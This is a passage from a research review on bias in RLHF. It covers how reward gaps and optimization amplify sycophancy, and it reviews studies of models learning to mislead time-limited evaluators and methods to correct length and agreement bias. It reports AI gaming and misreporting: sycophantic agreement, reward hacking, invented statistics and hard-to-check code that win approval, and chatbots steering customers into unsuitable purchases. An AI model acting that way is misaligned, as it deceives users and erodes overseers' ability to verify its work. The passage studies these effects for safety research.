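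Because B averages log-odds, it can have a different sign from a simple count of wins. Suppose 90% of the agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, while the other 10% fawn so much that they win only 1% of the time. Agreeing answers then win 54% of all comparisons, but B is −0.09 because the few that almost always lose have strongly negative log-odds. Auditors who only counted how often evaluators chose agreement would get the sign of the gap wrong.

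The equality between B and the reward gap can also fail when preferences don't fit on one scale. The paper constructs a case with two agreeing answers and two corrections in which evaluators' preferences run in a circle. They mostly prefer the first correction to one of the agreeing answers, that answer to the second correction, and the second correction to the first. B is 0.32 in this case, but the best-fitting reward model gives corrections the higher average score. The direction of the reward gap is safer to infer from a larger B. If B is 0.20 and all the preference probabilities lie between 10% and 90%, the paper's bound guarantees a gap in the same direction only if the reward model's predictions for mixed pairs are off by less than 1.8 percentage points on average.

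Shapira and colleagues suggest that some evaluators choose the more supportive reply even when they don't share the user's belief, while others share the misconception and choose the reply that matches it. If shared misconceptions explain much of the bias, it should be strongest when people judge answers to their own prompts. The paper leaves this as a conjecture, but it is consistent with the stronger preference for agreement among Chatbot Arena voters, who judge answers to prompts they wrote.

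### What optimization does with the gap

In the notation of Shapira and colleagues, the best policy under the RLHF objective is

$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z_x(\beta)}$$

Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. A larger β here means more optimization pressure, whereas in many RLHF papers it means a heavier KL penalty and so less pressure.

Suppose the starting model agrees with the false belief about muscle in 30% of its answers, every agreeing answer scores 0.20, and every correction scores 0. The odds of agreement start at 3 to 7, and each one-unit increase in β multiplies them by e^0.20, or about 1.22.

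| Optimization pressure (β) | Odds of agreement multiplied by | Share of answers that agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (starting model) | 1 | 30% |
| 1 | 1.22 | 34% |
| 5 | 2.7 | 54% |
| 10 | 7.4 | 76% |

The evaluators' preference is 55% in every row. More preference pairs wouldn't change the result, because the reward model in this example already reproduces the evaluators' choices exactly. The increase comes from the objective, which rewards the policy for moving further toward what evaluators slightly prefer.

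For rewards that vary from answer to answer, the change in agreement is

$$P_{\pi_\beta}(A=1) - P_{\pi_{\mathrm{base}}}(A=1) = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}\big(A,\, e^{\beta r}\big)}{Z_x(\beta)}$$

The covariance is calculated over the starting model's answers. If agreeing answers have a higher average e^(βr) than the others, the covariance is positive and training makes agreement more common. With the numbers above and β at 1, the covariance is 0.047 and Z is 1.07, which gives the 4.4-percentage-point rise from 30% to 34%. The same equation holds for any bounded measure of behaviour, so A could also stand for a confident tone or the use of a numbered list.

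Under weak optimization a simpler condition is enough. When β is small, e^(βr) is close to 1 + βr, so the change is approximately

$$\beta\, p\,(1-p) \times \text{mean reward gap}$$

where p is the starting model's probability of agreeing. Agreement rises if agreeing answers score higher on average and falls if corrections do. In the example, this estimate is 4.2 points at β = 1, close to the exact 4.4.

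### Picking the best of several answers

Best-of-N picks the highest-scoring answer, so the size of the gap doesn't matter if every agreeing answer outscores every correction. In the same example, the user sees a correction only when all N candidates are corrections. With four candidates, that happens 24% of the time (0.7⁴), so the user sees an agreeing answer 76% of the time. With 16 candidates, the user sees an agreeing answer over 99% of the time.

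Shrinking the gap from 0.20 to 0.02 would leave both figures the same, but the KL-penalized policy would then need β = 100 instead of 10 to reach 76%. A bias too small to matter much in ordinary training can therefore decide the outcome when a developer uses the reward model to choose between samples.

The general result for best-of-N resembles the earlier equation, with the exponential replaced by a power of the answer's rank:

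$$P_N(A=1) - P_{\mathrm{base}}(A=1) = N\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(A,\, U^{N-1}\big)$$

U is the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher than the one in question. As N grows, the power gives nearly all the weight to answers near the top of the ranking. (This version assumes no tied scores, which is why the example above needs the direct calculation.)

### When rewards vary within each group

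Real reward models give agreeing answers a range of scores, because some are clearer, longer or better written than others. The same is true of corrections. Suppose the average gap is still 0.20, but scores within each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The ranking then depends mostly on qualities other than agreement, so best-of-4 raises the share of agreeing answers from 30% to only about 34%, and best-of-16 to about 38%.

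The variation weakens the effect of best-of-N, but it doesn't change the KL-penalized policy's shares if both groups have the same bell-shaped spread. They remain 34%, 54% and 76%, because the spread raises the average of e^(βr) by the same factor in both groups.

When scores are more spread out for one kind of answer than for the other, stronger optimization can reverse the direction of the effect. In a case adapted from the paper, every agreeing answer scores 1, while 95% of corrections score 0 and the other 5%, which are unusually clear, score 3. Agreeing answers have a much higher average score, so weak optimization favours them, and at β = 1 their share rises from 30% to 37%. At β = 2 the few excellent corrections dominate, and the share of agreeing answers drops to 13%. With best-of-N, the share reaches 71% at N = 8, then falls to 10% at N = 64, when the candidates usually include at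 least one excellent correction.

A reversal can also go the other way. In the earlier example of fawning answers, the average reward favours corrections, but only because evaluators strongly dislike a tenth of the agreeing answers. Optimization soon makes those answers rare and leaves the agreeing answers that evaluators mildly prefer. At β = 1, agreement has risen from 30% to 37%, although one would expect a fall from the average gap. A developer who measures only that gap can therefore wrongly predict either a rise or a fall once optimization is strong, and needs to look at the highest-scoring answers as well.

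### How often reward models favour agreement

To see how common such gaps are, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions from SycophancyEval, Sharma and colleagues' test set, which draws on general-knowledge collections such as TriviaQA and TruthfulQA. In some prompts the user hesitantly suggests an answer. In others the user responds to the model's first answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"

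Each prompt had 128 answers, half from a model told to support the user's stance and half from the same model told to put factual accuracy first. Three public reward models, ranging from about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters, then scored the answers. All three had trained on human comparisons rather than AI feedback.

Answers that agreed with the user had a higher average score than corrections on roughly 30–40% of prompts. This share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer. The reward models favoured corrections on most prompts, where the theory predicts that weak optimization would make a model less sycophantic.

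The 30–40% may partly reflect style. An instruction to support the user probably produces a warmer and more assured answer, and the researchers didn't control for length or sentiment. The instructed answers may also differ from those the starting model would write without the instruction, which the theorems average over. Not every prompt contains a factual mistake. In one, the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue, and in one of the listed templates the user suggests the correct answer.

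The second experiment tested whether the sign of the gap predicts the effect of optimization. The researchers split the prompts by whether the reward model favoured agreement or correction, then had a different language model, a version of Llama 3 fine-tuned on example answers, write N answers to each prompt. The same reward model picked the best answer. As N grew, sycophancy increased on the prompts where the reward model favoured agreement and decreased on the others, as predicted.

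This success is somewhat expected, because the same reward model both sorted the prompts and selected the answers. The result still shows that the average gap carried over to another model's answers, and that unusual high-scoring answers didn't reverse the overall direction. But the test provides little evidence about how closely the size of the gap matches the size of the change.

They also compared the fine-tuned Llama 3 with a version that had gone through PPO, and found the PPO version more sycophantic across the full set of prompts. That can happen even if rewards favour correction on most prompts. For instance, if agreement rises by 20 points on 35% of prompts and falls by 5 points on the rest, the average still rises by almost 4 points.

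None of these experiments measured evaluators' choices. The step from biased comparisons to a biased reward therefore rests on the mathematics, which assumes unlimited preference data and a reward model flexible enough to fit it. The step from reward to policy assumes that training finds the exact optimum. Actual training has limited data and doesn't find the exact optimum. Errors in the reward model can also have effects of their own. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) cites theoretical work in which best-of-N does worse at large N because it selects answers that the reward model has overrated.

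### When the model is sure of its answer

Because of the factor p(1 − p) in the weak-optimization formula, training changes the share of agreeing answers very little when the starting model almost never agrees with the false belief. If it agrees in 0.1% of answers instead of 30%, the same reward gap at β = 10 raises the share to only 0.7%. The odds still grow more than sevenfold, but they start very low. If the model never agrees, the share stays at zero.

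Knowing a fact doesn't always protect a model in this way, because p is the probability that it agrees after the user has spoken. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, measured how firmly 13 versions of open models held their answers to multiple-choice questions. They then added "I think the answer is X", naming a wrong option, either before the question or as a reply to the model's answer. This made the post-trained models switch on 12–52% of the questions they otherwise got right when it came before the question, and on 61–100% when it came as a reply. Several models gave up nearly all of even their firmest answers. A model can thus be almost certain of a fact when asked neutrally and still be likely to agree with a user who disputes it, so training can still amplify the bias substantially.

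### Does preference training cause most sycophancy?

The theorems describe what happens if the reward favours agreement. They don't establish how much of a finished model's sycophancy comes from the reward, and recent studies of open models suggest that this share varies a great deal.

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three sycophancy tests on SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 after each stage of training. The tests measured whether the models gave up correct answers under pressure, echoed a user's opinions, and flattered people who asked for advice. Preference training raised the sycophancy score in four of the nine combinations of model and test, by 4.2 points on average. It lowered the score in four others, and the average change over all nine was close to zero. Before preference training, when the models had only learned to imitate example answers, they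 already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they showed afterward.

Earlier preference training may still have contributed, because many of those example answers came from large commercial models that had undergone it. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't trace this influence.

The effect of training also depends on the type of sycophancy. Yao and colleagues found that pretrained models already give weight to a claim in the prompt, and more weight when it comes from a professor than from an unreliable stranger. Dropping an answer after a plain "Are you sure? I don't think that's right" was much rarer before post-training. In OLMo 2, this behaviour increased with each training stage, but in Tülu 3 it was strongest after the model had learned from example answers, and preference training reduced it.

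Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found a much larger effect in OLMo 3. Under pressure, the model abandoned correct answers 12% of the time before the DPO stage and 32% after it. For the same stage, Yang and colleagues measured a rise of only 3.3 points, from 60.5% to 63.8%. Yang and colleagues used mathematical and medical questions, with rebuttals that escalated to invented arguments and citations, so the model already gave way most of the time before DPO.

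The preference data did not appear to favour agreement, which would have been the most obvious explanation for the rise to 32%. Blank and colleagues had an AI evaluator rate every pair. The chosen answers endorsed the user's stance 5.9% of the time and the rejected ones 6.4%. When only one answer in a pair endorsed a false premise, it was the chosen answer 10.6% of the time.

The cause appears to be which models wrote the answers. In half of the data, Qwen3-32B wrote every chosen answer and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote every rejected one, the same shortcut that gave the largest fine-tuning gain in Melikidze and colleagues' experiments. The large Qwen model gives in to pressure 22.5 times as often as the small one. DPO moves a model toward whatever distinguishes the chosen answers from the rejected ones, which seems to include a tendency to give in, even though few answers visibly show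 it. Training on this half alone produced a rate of 35%, which fell to 0.6% when the researchers swapped the chosen and rejected labels. Across 15 pairs of models, the ratio between the two models' rates explained about three-quarters of the variation in the trained model's rate.

Yang and colleagues removed the pairs that seemed most responsible, up to 60,000 of 260,000, but this didn't help. They found a possible trace of the diffuse signal in the models' internal activity. In all three model families, the chosen answers activated a pattern associated with sycophancy slightly more than the rejected ones did.

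A reward gap can therefore arise even if no evaluator prefers agreement. This is consistent with the account of optimization by Shapira and colleagues, which applies to a gap from any source, but it makes a sycophantic model weaker evidence of biased evaluators. The OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 results can't show how much human bias contributes, because their labels came from AI evaluators or assumptions about model quality. A direct test would train two copies of the same model, one on judgments from people rating answers to their own prompts and the other on judgments from people rating answers to strangers' prompts, and compare the results.

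## Whether training on approval teaches models to mislead evaluators

One answer can also earn a higher reward than another because its mistakes are harder to find. If evaluators lack the time to find errors, training on their approval may therefore make a model more persuasive without making it more accurate.

Suppose a policy answers a share c of questions correctly, and evaluators approve every correct answer and catch a share d of the wrong ones. Then

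$$\text{approval} = c + (1-c)(1-d)$$

If evaluators approve every correct answer and every error they miss, a model that is right half the time and has 60% of its errors caught gets 70% approval. Raising correctness to 60% lifts approval to 76%, and so does keeping correctness at 50% while evaluators catch only 48% of errors. If evaluators catch only 20% of errors, the same ten-point gain in correctness adds just two points of approval, so training only weakly rewards correctness. A policy that can't work out the correct answer can gain approval only by getting evaluators to catch fewer of its errors.

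### Three minutes for a story, ten for a program

Wen and colleagues tested with human evaluators whether training on approval teaches models to mislead, in a paper published at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025. They use "mislead" to mean an effect on evaluators that the developers didn't intend, and the experiment doesn't require the model to plan to deceive.

One task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages that average 5,000 tokens, or nearly 4,000 words. The policy, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, picked one of two answers and argued for it. Thirty-five evaluators hired through Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. They could see the passage, but at 250 words a minute they could read only about a fifth of it. In the other task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge a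 program. Evaluators earned more money for correct verdicts.

The researchers trained the story policy twice, once with a reward model that had learned from people's verdicts on arguments about such passages and once with one that had learned from Chatbot Arena votes. They rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests. In each setting, evaluators judged answers that the model gave to 250 questions before and after training, without knowing which version had written them.

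| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, verdicts on arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. The last column covers only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, about 100 in each setting, so a change in question difficulty can't explain the rise. The evaluators didn't put in less effort either. They used their full three minutes on the stories and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the earlier ones (558 seconds against 540). The evidence is weakest for programs, where nine of the ten students made more errors after the model was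 trained, but the result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.049).

An error rate of 58.5% is worse than guessing between two answers. In the first row, approval rose by only 6 points while errors rose by 15.6. If about half the answers in that setting were correct both before and after training, the arguments led evaluators to accept correct answers about ten points less often and wrong answers more often.

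Evaluators' comments suggest why they accepted the wrong answers. Before training, the story policy sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other. After training, its arguments were more consistent and the evidence it invented was more relevant. In a question about funding open-access journals, it backed a wrong answer with made-up economic statistics, and an evaluator cited them as a reason to agree.

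The trained model's incorrect programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators relied on tests instead of reading the code. One program passed all three tests an evaluator wrote but only 32.6% of the full test set. The starting model's program for the same problem passed 58.1%, yet evaluators rejected it because its clear structure made a missing condition easy to see.

As a control, Wen and colleagues trained policies on the true reward. Correctness rose, approval rose only slightly or fell, and acceptance of wrong answers grew much less than with the flawed reward. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning in general, caused the larger increase.

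### What the models could see

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, argue that the flaws in the reward were much larger than readers of the original paper would assume. While trying to extend the work, they noticed that each of their copies of the trained policy gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The published starting model already chose B in 88.5% of cases.

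The cause was in the code, which cut the stories to fit a limit of 482 tokens, less than a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to check whether the shortened stories still held enough information to settle the questions, and it judged that they did not for 88.6% of the training set and 86.4% of the validation set. The reward model received the question, the two options and the policy's argument, but no story, so it could not tell a real quotation from an invented one.

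In the formula, c could hardly rise and the reward model's d was very low, so a more convincing argument was almost the only way to get a higher score. The original paper lists the training inputs as a question and answer options, but it doesn't draw attention to the missing stories, and it describes the procedure as a standard RLHF pipeline.

The time limits also played a smaller role than the hypothesis suggests. The task-specific reward model was trained on verdicts from people who had been told to do their best without a time limit. For the story questions, time pressure therefore affected the evaluators who tested the policy but not those whose judgments were used to train it.

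Chandna and colleagues reran the setting based on Chatbot Arena votes. They gave both the policy and the reward model the full text of the story, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can process much longer texts, and rewrote the prompts so that the policy reasoned before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original it had fallen from about 52% to about 50%. Their appendix gives a rise from 36% to 70% for the training curves. They no longer found reward hacking, which they define as the reward model's score rising while accuracy falls.

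They found milder flaws in the programming task. Roughly a third of the problem descriptions were cut off, and the policy could write at most 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, hard-to-read code. But they would be somewhat surprised if these flaws explained most of the effect in that task.

### A bug or a realistic evaluator?

Chandna and colleagues showed their findings to the original authors before publishing their critique, and the version posted on the forum LessWrong in December 2025 includes the reply. The original authors say the flaws in the reward models are an intrinsic part of the design. They withheld the story to imitate a person with too little time to check a long article against every argument. They say they neither prompted the model to deceive nor rewarded it for doing so. They also point out that popular training software commonly shortens inputs, and that many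 companies can't afford to train on long ones.

The critics answer that evaluators in the earlier research this design drew on had help that the reward model lacked, such as an opposing debater or a tool that checked quotations.

Withholding the story is easier to defend for the reward model than for the policy. A reward model without the story roughly resembles an evaluator who doesn't open the source, though even a hurried evaluator can search a passage for a quotation. Hiding most of the story from the policy removes its alternative to persuasion, which is working out the right answer, and has nothing to do with the limits of evaluators. The control complicates this objection a little, since correctness did rise when the researchers rewarded it directly. If that run used the same shortened stories, the policy could still learn something from them.

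One result of the rerun is hard to reconcile with the critics' claim that the missing information was entirely responsible for the reward hacking. When they kept the new model and prompts but went back to shortened stories and a reward model without access to the story, accuracy stayed near chance but didn't fall, so by their definition there was no reward hacking. The full stories account for the large gain in accuracy, but the new model or the new prompts were enough to stop the decline. The critics didn't test those two changes separately because each full run took eight high-end processors about three days and they had a small academic budget.

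They also trained the policy against a new, much better reward model, which could read the whole story and was prompted to distrust any quotation not marked as verified. Training against a reward model that catches most errors should reward correctness, as the formula predicts. The result is therefore good evidence that well-informed supervision works, but we can't conclude much from it about training on the approval of people who can't check.

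The critics also did not repeat the human study. A policy with 72% accuracy still gets 28% of questions wrong, and only human judges could show whether those wrong answers had become more convincing than before.

Wen and colleagues' measurements of their evaluators remain valid. People did accept more wrong answers from the trained models, and the critics offer no strong alternative explanation for the results on programs. But the story experiments no longer support the claim that ordinary RLHF produces an effect of this size. The critics accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and that this has happened in deployed systems trained on users' reactions, plausibly including the GPT-4o update of April 2025. They doubt only that this experiment shows how strong the incentive is when paid evaluators make the judgments.

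### Other evidence from human evaluators

The main objection to the story task doesn't apply to a shopping experiment in which the model had the facts. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots to advise customers who needed a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot could see every product's features, but the customer couldn't. They trained one version on ratings given right after the conversation, and another on ratings given after a simulation of how the purchase turned out.

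Two hundred people then each used one of the two versions. At the end of the conversation, they rated the two almost equally, at 3.74 and 3.69 out of 5. After they learned whether their purchase met the requirement, the rating of the version trained on immediate approval fell to 2.65, while the other's was 3.71. On a scale where an unsuitable purchase counts as −1, no purchase as 0 and the cheapest suitable product as 1, people who used the version trained on immediate approval averaged −0.16, and those who used the other averaged 0.43.

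A model that had the correct information still led people into bad purchases, and they didn't notice at the time. But the ratings used for training came from a language model. Nobody in the human study used a chatbot without this training, so the evidence that training made the advice worse comes from simulated customers, whose satisfaction rose during training as the value of their purchases fell. The customers also lacked information rather than time. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar pattern on a shopping benchmark, where RLHF raised satisfaction ratings along with four kinds of misleading language. These included unverified claims and paltering, which means using true statements to give a false impression.

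Answers can also become harder to check when approval plays no part in training. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a model on school mathematics and rewarded only correct final answers. Its solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. Before training, contractors with 45 seconds per solution could reliably tell right from wrong, but afterwards they were slower and less accurate. A rise in evaluators' overall error rate is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned to persuade. The rate at which they accept wrong answers is a better measure, and it rose in all three of Wen and colleagues' settings.

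The same researchers also rewarded a "sneaky" version of the model for wrong solutions that a smaller language model accepted. Over successive rounds, the contractors caught fewer of its mistakes too. Tricks that work on a model acting as judge can thus also work on people, which the critics' rerun did not test. Kirchner and colleagues warn that this result came from a pilot study with design flaws, and here the training openly rewarded deception. They also trained a "helpful" version to give correct solutions that the smaller model could verify. Contractors found its solutions as easy to check as the original ones, but it solved fewer problems than the model trained on correctness alone. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) proposes a way to avoid this drop in performance but leaves human evaluation for future work.

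In the studies by Kirchner and colleagues and Wen and colleagues, people missed errors with time limits of 45 seconds, three minutes and ten minutes, on quite different tasks. Neither group varied its time limits, so the results don't show how many more errors people would catch with twice as much time.

### An experiment that could settle it

A decisive test would always give the policy the full story and vary only how much time evaluators have. One group would judge arguments in three minutes and another in fifteen, with the same passages and instructions. Researchers would train a reward model on each group's judgments, then train a copy of the same policy against each reward model with equal optimization pressure. A third copy, trained on the true answers, would show how much harder the arguments become to judge when approval isn't rewarded.

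New evaluators would then judge all three policies and the starting model under both time limits. If the hypothesis is right, they will accept more wrong answers from the policy trained on three-minute judgments than from either the policy trained on fifteen-minute judgments or the starting model. If the critics are right that a policy with enough information mostly learns to be correct, both policies will become more accurate and the acceptance of wrong answers will hardly change.

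The final comparison takes far less evaluator time than collecting the training data. Detecting a rise from 45% to 55% in the share of wrong answers that evaluators accept requires about 390 wrong answers per policy, or roughly 20 hours of judging at three minutes per answer. It requires somewhat more in practice because judgments by the same person are not independent. Wen and colleagues' task-specific reward model used 8,525 judgments, which would take about 430 hours at three minutes each and 2,100 hours at fifteen.

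## Correcting bias after the judgments are collected

Developers can correct for bias in judgments they have already collected by changing the preference pairs, the reward model, the formula that links choices to rewards, or the reward they use to train the policy. Giving evaluators more time makes new judgments more expensive and does not correct existing ones.

### Balancing or reweighting the pairs

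Length bias is the easiest to correct in the data because a program can count tokens. In *ChatGLM-RLHF*, Hou, Niu and colleagues (2024) describe how Zhipu AI did this for its ChatGLM chatbot, using 221,866 human comparisons of answers that averaged 268 tokens. They grouped pairs of answers by their difference in length, then balanced the pairs in each group so that the better answer was longer as often as it was shorter.

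Suppose the bucket for differences of 50 to 100 tokens holds 600 pairs in which the longer answer won and 400 in which it lost. Dropping 200 of the 600 at random leaves 400 of each, so always picking the longer answer is right only half the time. Balancing only the dataset as a whole wouldn't be enough. If the better answer was 200 tokens longer in half of all pairs and 10 tokens shorter in the other half, the counts would match, but a reward model could still learn that a much longer answer is better. Hou and colleagues note that narrower buckets reduce length bias more.

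Dropping pairs wastes evaluators' work. At seven minutes per comparison, the 200 discarded pairs took about 23 hours to judge. In some of those pairs, evaluators may also have been right to prefer the longer answer because it contained more information.

Hou and colleagues found that biases remained in the reward model despite these efforts. During PPO, they also subtracted the reward of a reference answer to the same prompt from each answer's reward, which made training more stable. The subtraction can't remove a preference for length, because it lowers the scores of all answers to a prompt by the same amount.

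A developer can also keep every pair but give the suspicious ones less weight. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a well-known psychology question. Linda is an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about discrimination. Is she more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement? Most people pick the second option, which can't be more likely than the first because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

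Horter and colleagues ask an AI evaluator for the probability D that a choice reflects such a bias, then turn it into a weight w inside the Bradley-Terry formula:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(w\,[r(A) - r(B)]\big), \qquad w = \sigma\big(k(\theta - D)\big)$$

The threshold θ sets how suspicious a choice must be before its weight drops, and k sets how sharply it drops. With θ at 0.5 and k at 10, a choice with D = 0.9 gets a weight of 0.018 and one with D = 0.1 gets 0.982. If three evaluators pick the feminist bank teller and one picks the bank teller, and the two answers start with equal scores, the correct choice has about 18 times as much influence on the scores as the other three combined. D depends on the answer chosen, so evaluators who answer correctly keep almost their full weight.

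The test used about 29,000 multiple-choice cases covering 29 cognitive biases, with labels that favoured the biased answer three times out of four. Before training, a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters chose the right answer 42.4% of the time. Training with ordinary weights lowered this to 1.8%, while training with adjusted weights raised it to 67.6%. With adjusted weights, the model was still right 53.5% of the time when biased labels outnumbered correct ones five to one.

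Horter and colleagues simulated the labels instead of collecting them from people. Each pair contained one answer known to be right and one known to be biased, a much clearer choice than a comparison of two essays. The correction also worked only where the AI evaluator could recognize the bias. The gain over ordinary weights exceeded 80 percentage points for the 21 types of bias that the evaluator detected with more than 85% accuracy, but was at most one point for the four types with accuracy below 55%. The researchers also used 20 labelled examples of each type to find and reverse cases where the evaluator's judgments were systematically backwards. They compared their method with fixed and random weights, so the experiment doesn't show whether the method beats letting the same AI evaluator pick the answers itself.

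### Taking length out of the reward model

Correcting the reward model leaves the preference pairs unchanged. The crudest method subtracts a fixed amount per token from each score, which assumes that every extra token inflates the score by the same amount.

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, found that this assumption was wrong for their reward models. They first trained an ordinary reward model, which picked up whatever length bias the data contained. Then they trained a small second network to predict an answer's reward from its length alone. The predicted reward rose almost in a straight line up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and in some cases dipped slightly.

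Suppose an answer's length adds one point to its score by 100 tokens and nothing more after that. A penalty of half a point per 100 tokens would then correct too little for a 100-token answer, leaving it half a point too high, and too much for a 300-token answer, leaving it half a point too low.

In the last stage, Zhao and colleagues alternated between training the two networks, eight steps at a time. The small network kept updating its curve, while the reward model learned to predict human choices and to keep its scores uncorrelated with the curve. The table shows how often the reward models agreed with human choices in Anthropic's HH data.

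| Reward model | When people chose the longer answer | When people chose the shorter answer | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary | 80.7% | 56.9% | 70.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, corrected | 73.6% | 65.7% | 69.8% |
| Gemma2-9B, ordinary | 80.9% | 47.6% | 66.4% |
| Gemma2-9B, corrected | 69.1% | 66.4% | 67.3% |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, which shows that it is a poor measure of length bias. When people preferred the shorter answer, the ordinary Gemma model was right slightly less than half the time. With best-of-8 selection, the corrected Qwen model picked answers averaging 125 tokens instead of 148, and their length-adjusted win rate against the starting model's answers, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 68.3% to 72.6%. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the right correlation between length and reward may not be zero.

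Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, correct a finished reward model without retraining it. For each answer, they estimate the typical score of answers of similar length and subtract it from that answer's score.

Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, also leave the reward model's training unchanged, but they intervene inside the model. Their method, CIRM, covers five features: length, number of paragraphs, exclamation marks, bold text, and the share of words repeated from the prompt. Using 500 examples, they look for neurons whose activity rises or falls with one of these features. When the reward model scores an answer, they fix those neurons, fewer than 2% of the total, at their median values. A feature then can't affect the score through those neurons, although it may still do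 so through others.

Shinoda and colleagues emphasize that CIRM avoids the usual trade-off, in which a correction raises accuracy when the better answer is plainer but lowers it when the better answer is more polished. In their results, CIRM often avoided this trade-off because it had little effect. With the reward model FsfairX, accuracy on RM-Bench pairs where the worse answer was more polished went from 49.8% to 49.0%. Huang and colleagues' calibration raised it to 80.1%, but cut accuracy on pairs where the better answer was more polished from 88.4% to 59.6%.

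CIRM helped somewhat more when reward models labelled pairs for DPO training. Llama-3-8B won 49.7% of comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo's answers when trained on FsfairX's labels, and 51.2% when Shinoda and colleagues applied CIRM to FsfairX. Its length-adjusted win rate rose from 37.8% to 39.5%. Simple length penalties and calibration raised the adjusted rate further, to 44.0% and 43.1%, but lowered the unadjusted rate, so which method looks best depends on which rate the developer trusts.

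### Bias terms for evaluators and a penalty for agreement

All of these methods treat the evaluators as one group. BA-DPO, a 2026 variant of DPO, instead estimates a bias term for each evaluator within the preference objective. In a simple version for length, the log-odds that evaluator k chooses A over B would be

$$r(A) - r(B) + b_k(\ell_A - \ell_B)$$

where ℓ is length in hundreds of words and b_k is that evaluator's own taste for length. Training fits the rewards and the bias terms together, then discards the bias terms.

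Suppose two evaluators judge the same set of pairs, in which one answer is always 100 words longer. One picks the longer answer 60% of the time (log-odds of 0.41) and the other 75% (1.10). Because the pairs are the same, the difference of 0.69 must come from the evaluators. But if both also overvalue length by another 0.3, comparing them won't reveal it, and the shared error becomes part of the learned reward. Bias terms can only show how evaluators differ from the group, so detecting a bias the whole group shares requires outside evidence.

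The terms also take a lot of data to estimate. After 100 judgments, the standard error of the 60% evaluator's log-odds is still about 0.2, and reducing it to 0.1 takes 400 judgments. Evaluators must also judge the same pairs or be assigned pairs at random. Otherwise, someone who was assigned mostly questions that need long answers would appear to have a length bias.

For sycophancy, Shapira and colleagues derive a correction to the reward used in training the policy. They look for the policy that stays as close as possible to the ordinary RLHF policy without agreeing with a false belief more often than the starting model did. The solution lowers the probability of every agreeing answer to a prompt by the same factor, which amounts to subtracting a penalty from its reward:

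$$\lambda(x) = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{\mathbb{E}[e^{\beta r}\mid A=1]}{\mathbb{E}[e^{\beta r}\mid A=0]}\right\}$$

The averages are again over the starting model's answers. A = 1 means the answer agrees, and a larger β means more optimization pressure. In the muscle example, where agreeing answers scored 0.20 points more than corrections, the penalty is 0.20 at any pressure, and agreement stays at 30%.

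When scores vary, the right penalty depends on the optimization pressure, β. For example, if agreeing answers score 1, 5% of corrections score 3, and the rest score 0, the right penalty is 0.33 at β = 1. At β = 2 it is zero, because the high-scoring corrections already reduce agreement. The average reward gap is 0.85, so subtracting it would overcorrect in both cases.

The penalty remains theoretical. To apply it, a developer would have to know which of a user's beliefs are false and recognize which answers endorse them, since agreeing with a true belief deserves no penalty. It also only prevents RLHF from increasing agreement with false beliefs, so a model that agreed with a false belief in 30% of its answers before RLHF would still do so afterward.

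### When the correction goes too far

*Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (Bu, Huo and colleagues, 2025) examined overcorrection, and Lamparth and colleagues summarize its results. On WebGPT, balancing the pairs by length lowered a reward model's accuracy by 3.2 percentage points. The policy trained with that reward model wrote answers averaging 125 tokens, compared with 198 for the starting model. GPT-4o judged its answers better than the uncorrected policy's in 25% of comparisons and worse in 45%.

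The damage was worst on prompts where the annotators had favoured the longer answer. Balancing more than doubled the reward model's failure rate on these prompts, as did a method that trains separate outputs for length and quality and then discards the length output. When a reward model treats detail as padding, someone who asks for a detailed explanation of a medical test result loses useful information.

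Singhal and colleagues had earlier found that balancing did even more harm. Their WebGPT reward model's accuracy dropped from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to chance. On Stack, the policy trained on balanced data still won 57% of comparisons with the ordinary policy, but on RLCD it won only 44%. Balancing also barely reduced the correlation between length and reward on RLCD (from 0.67 to 0.62), so a developer would have ended up with a worse policy and most of the length bias still in place.

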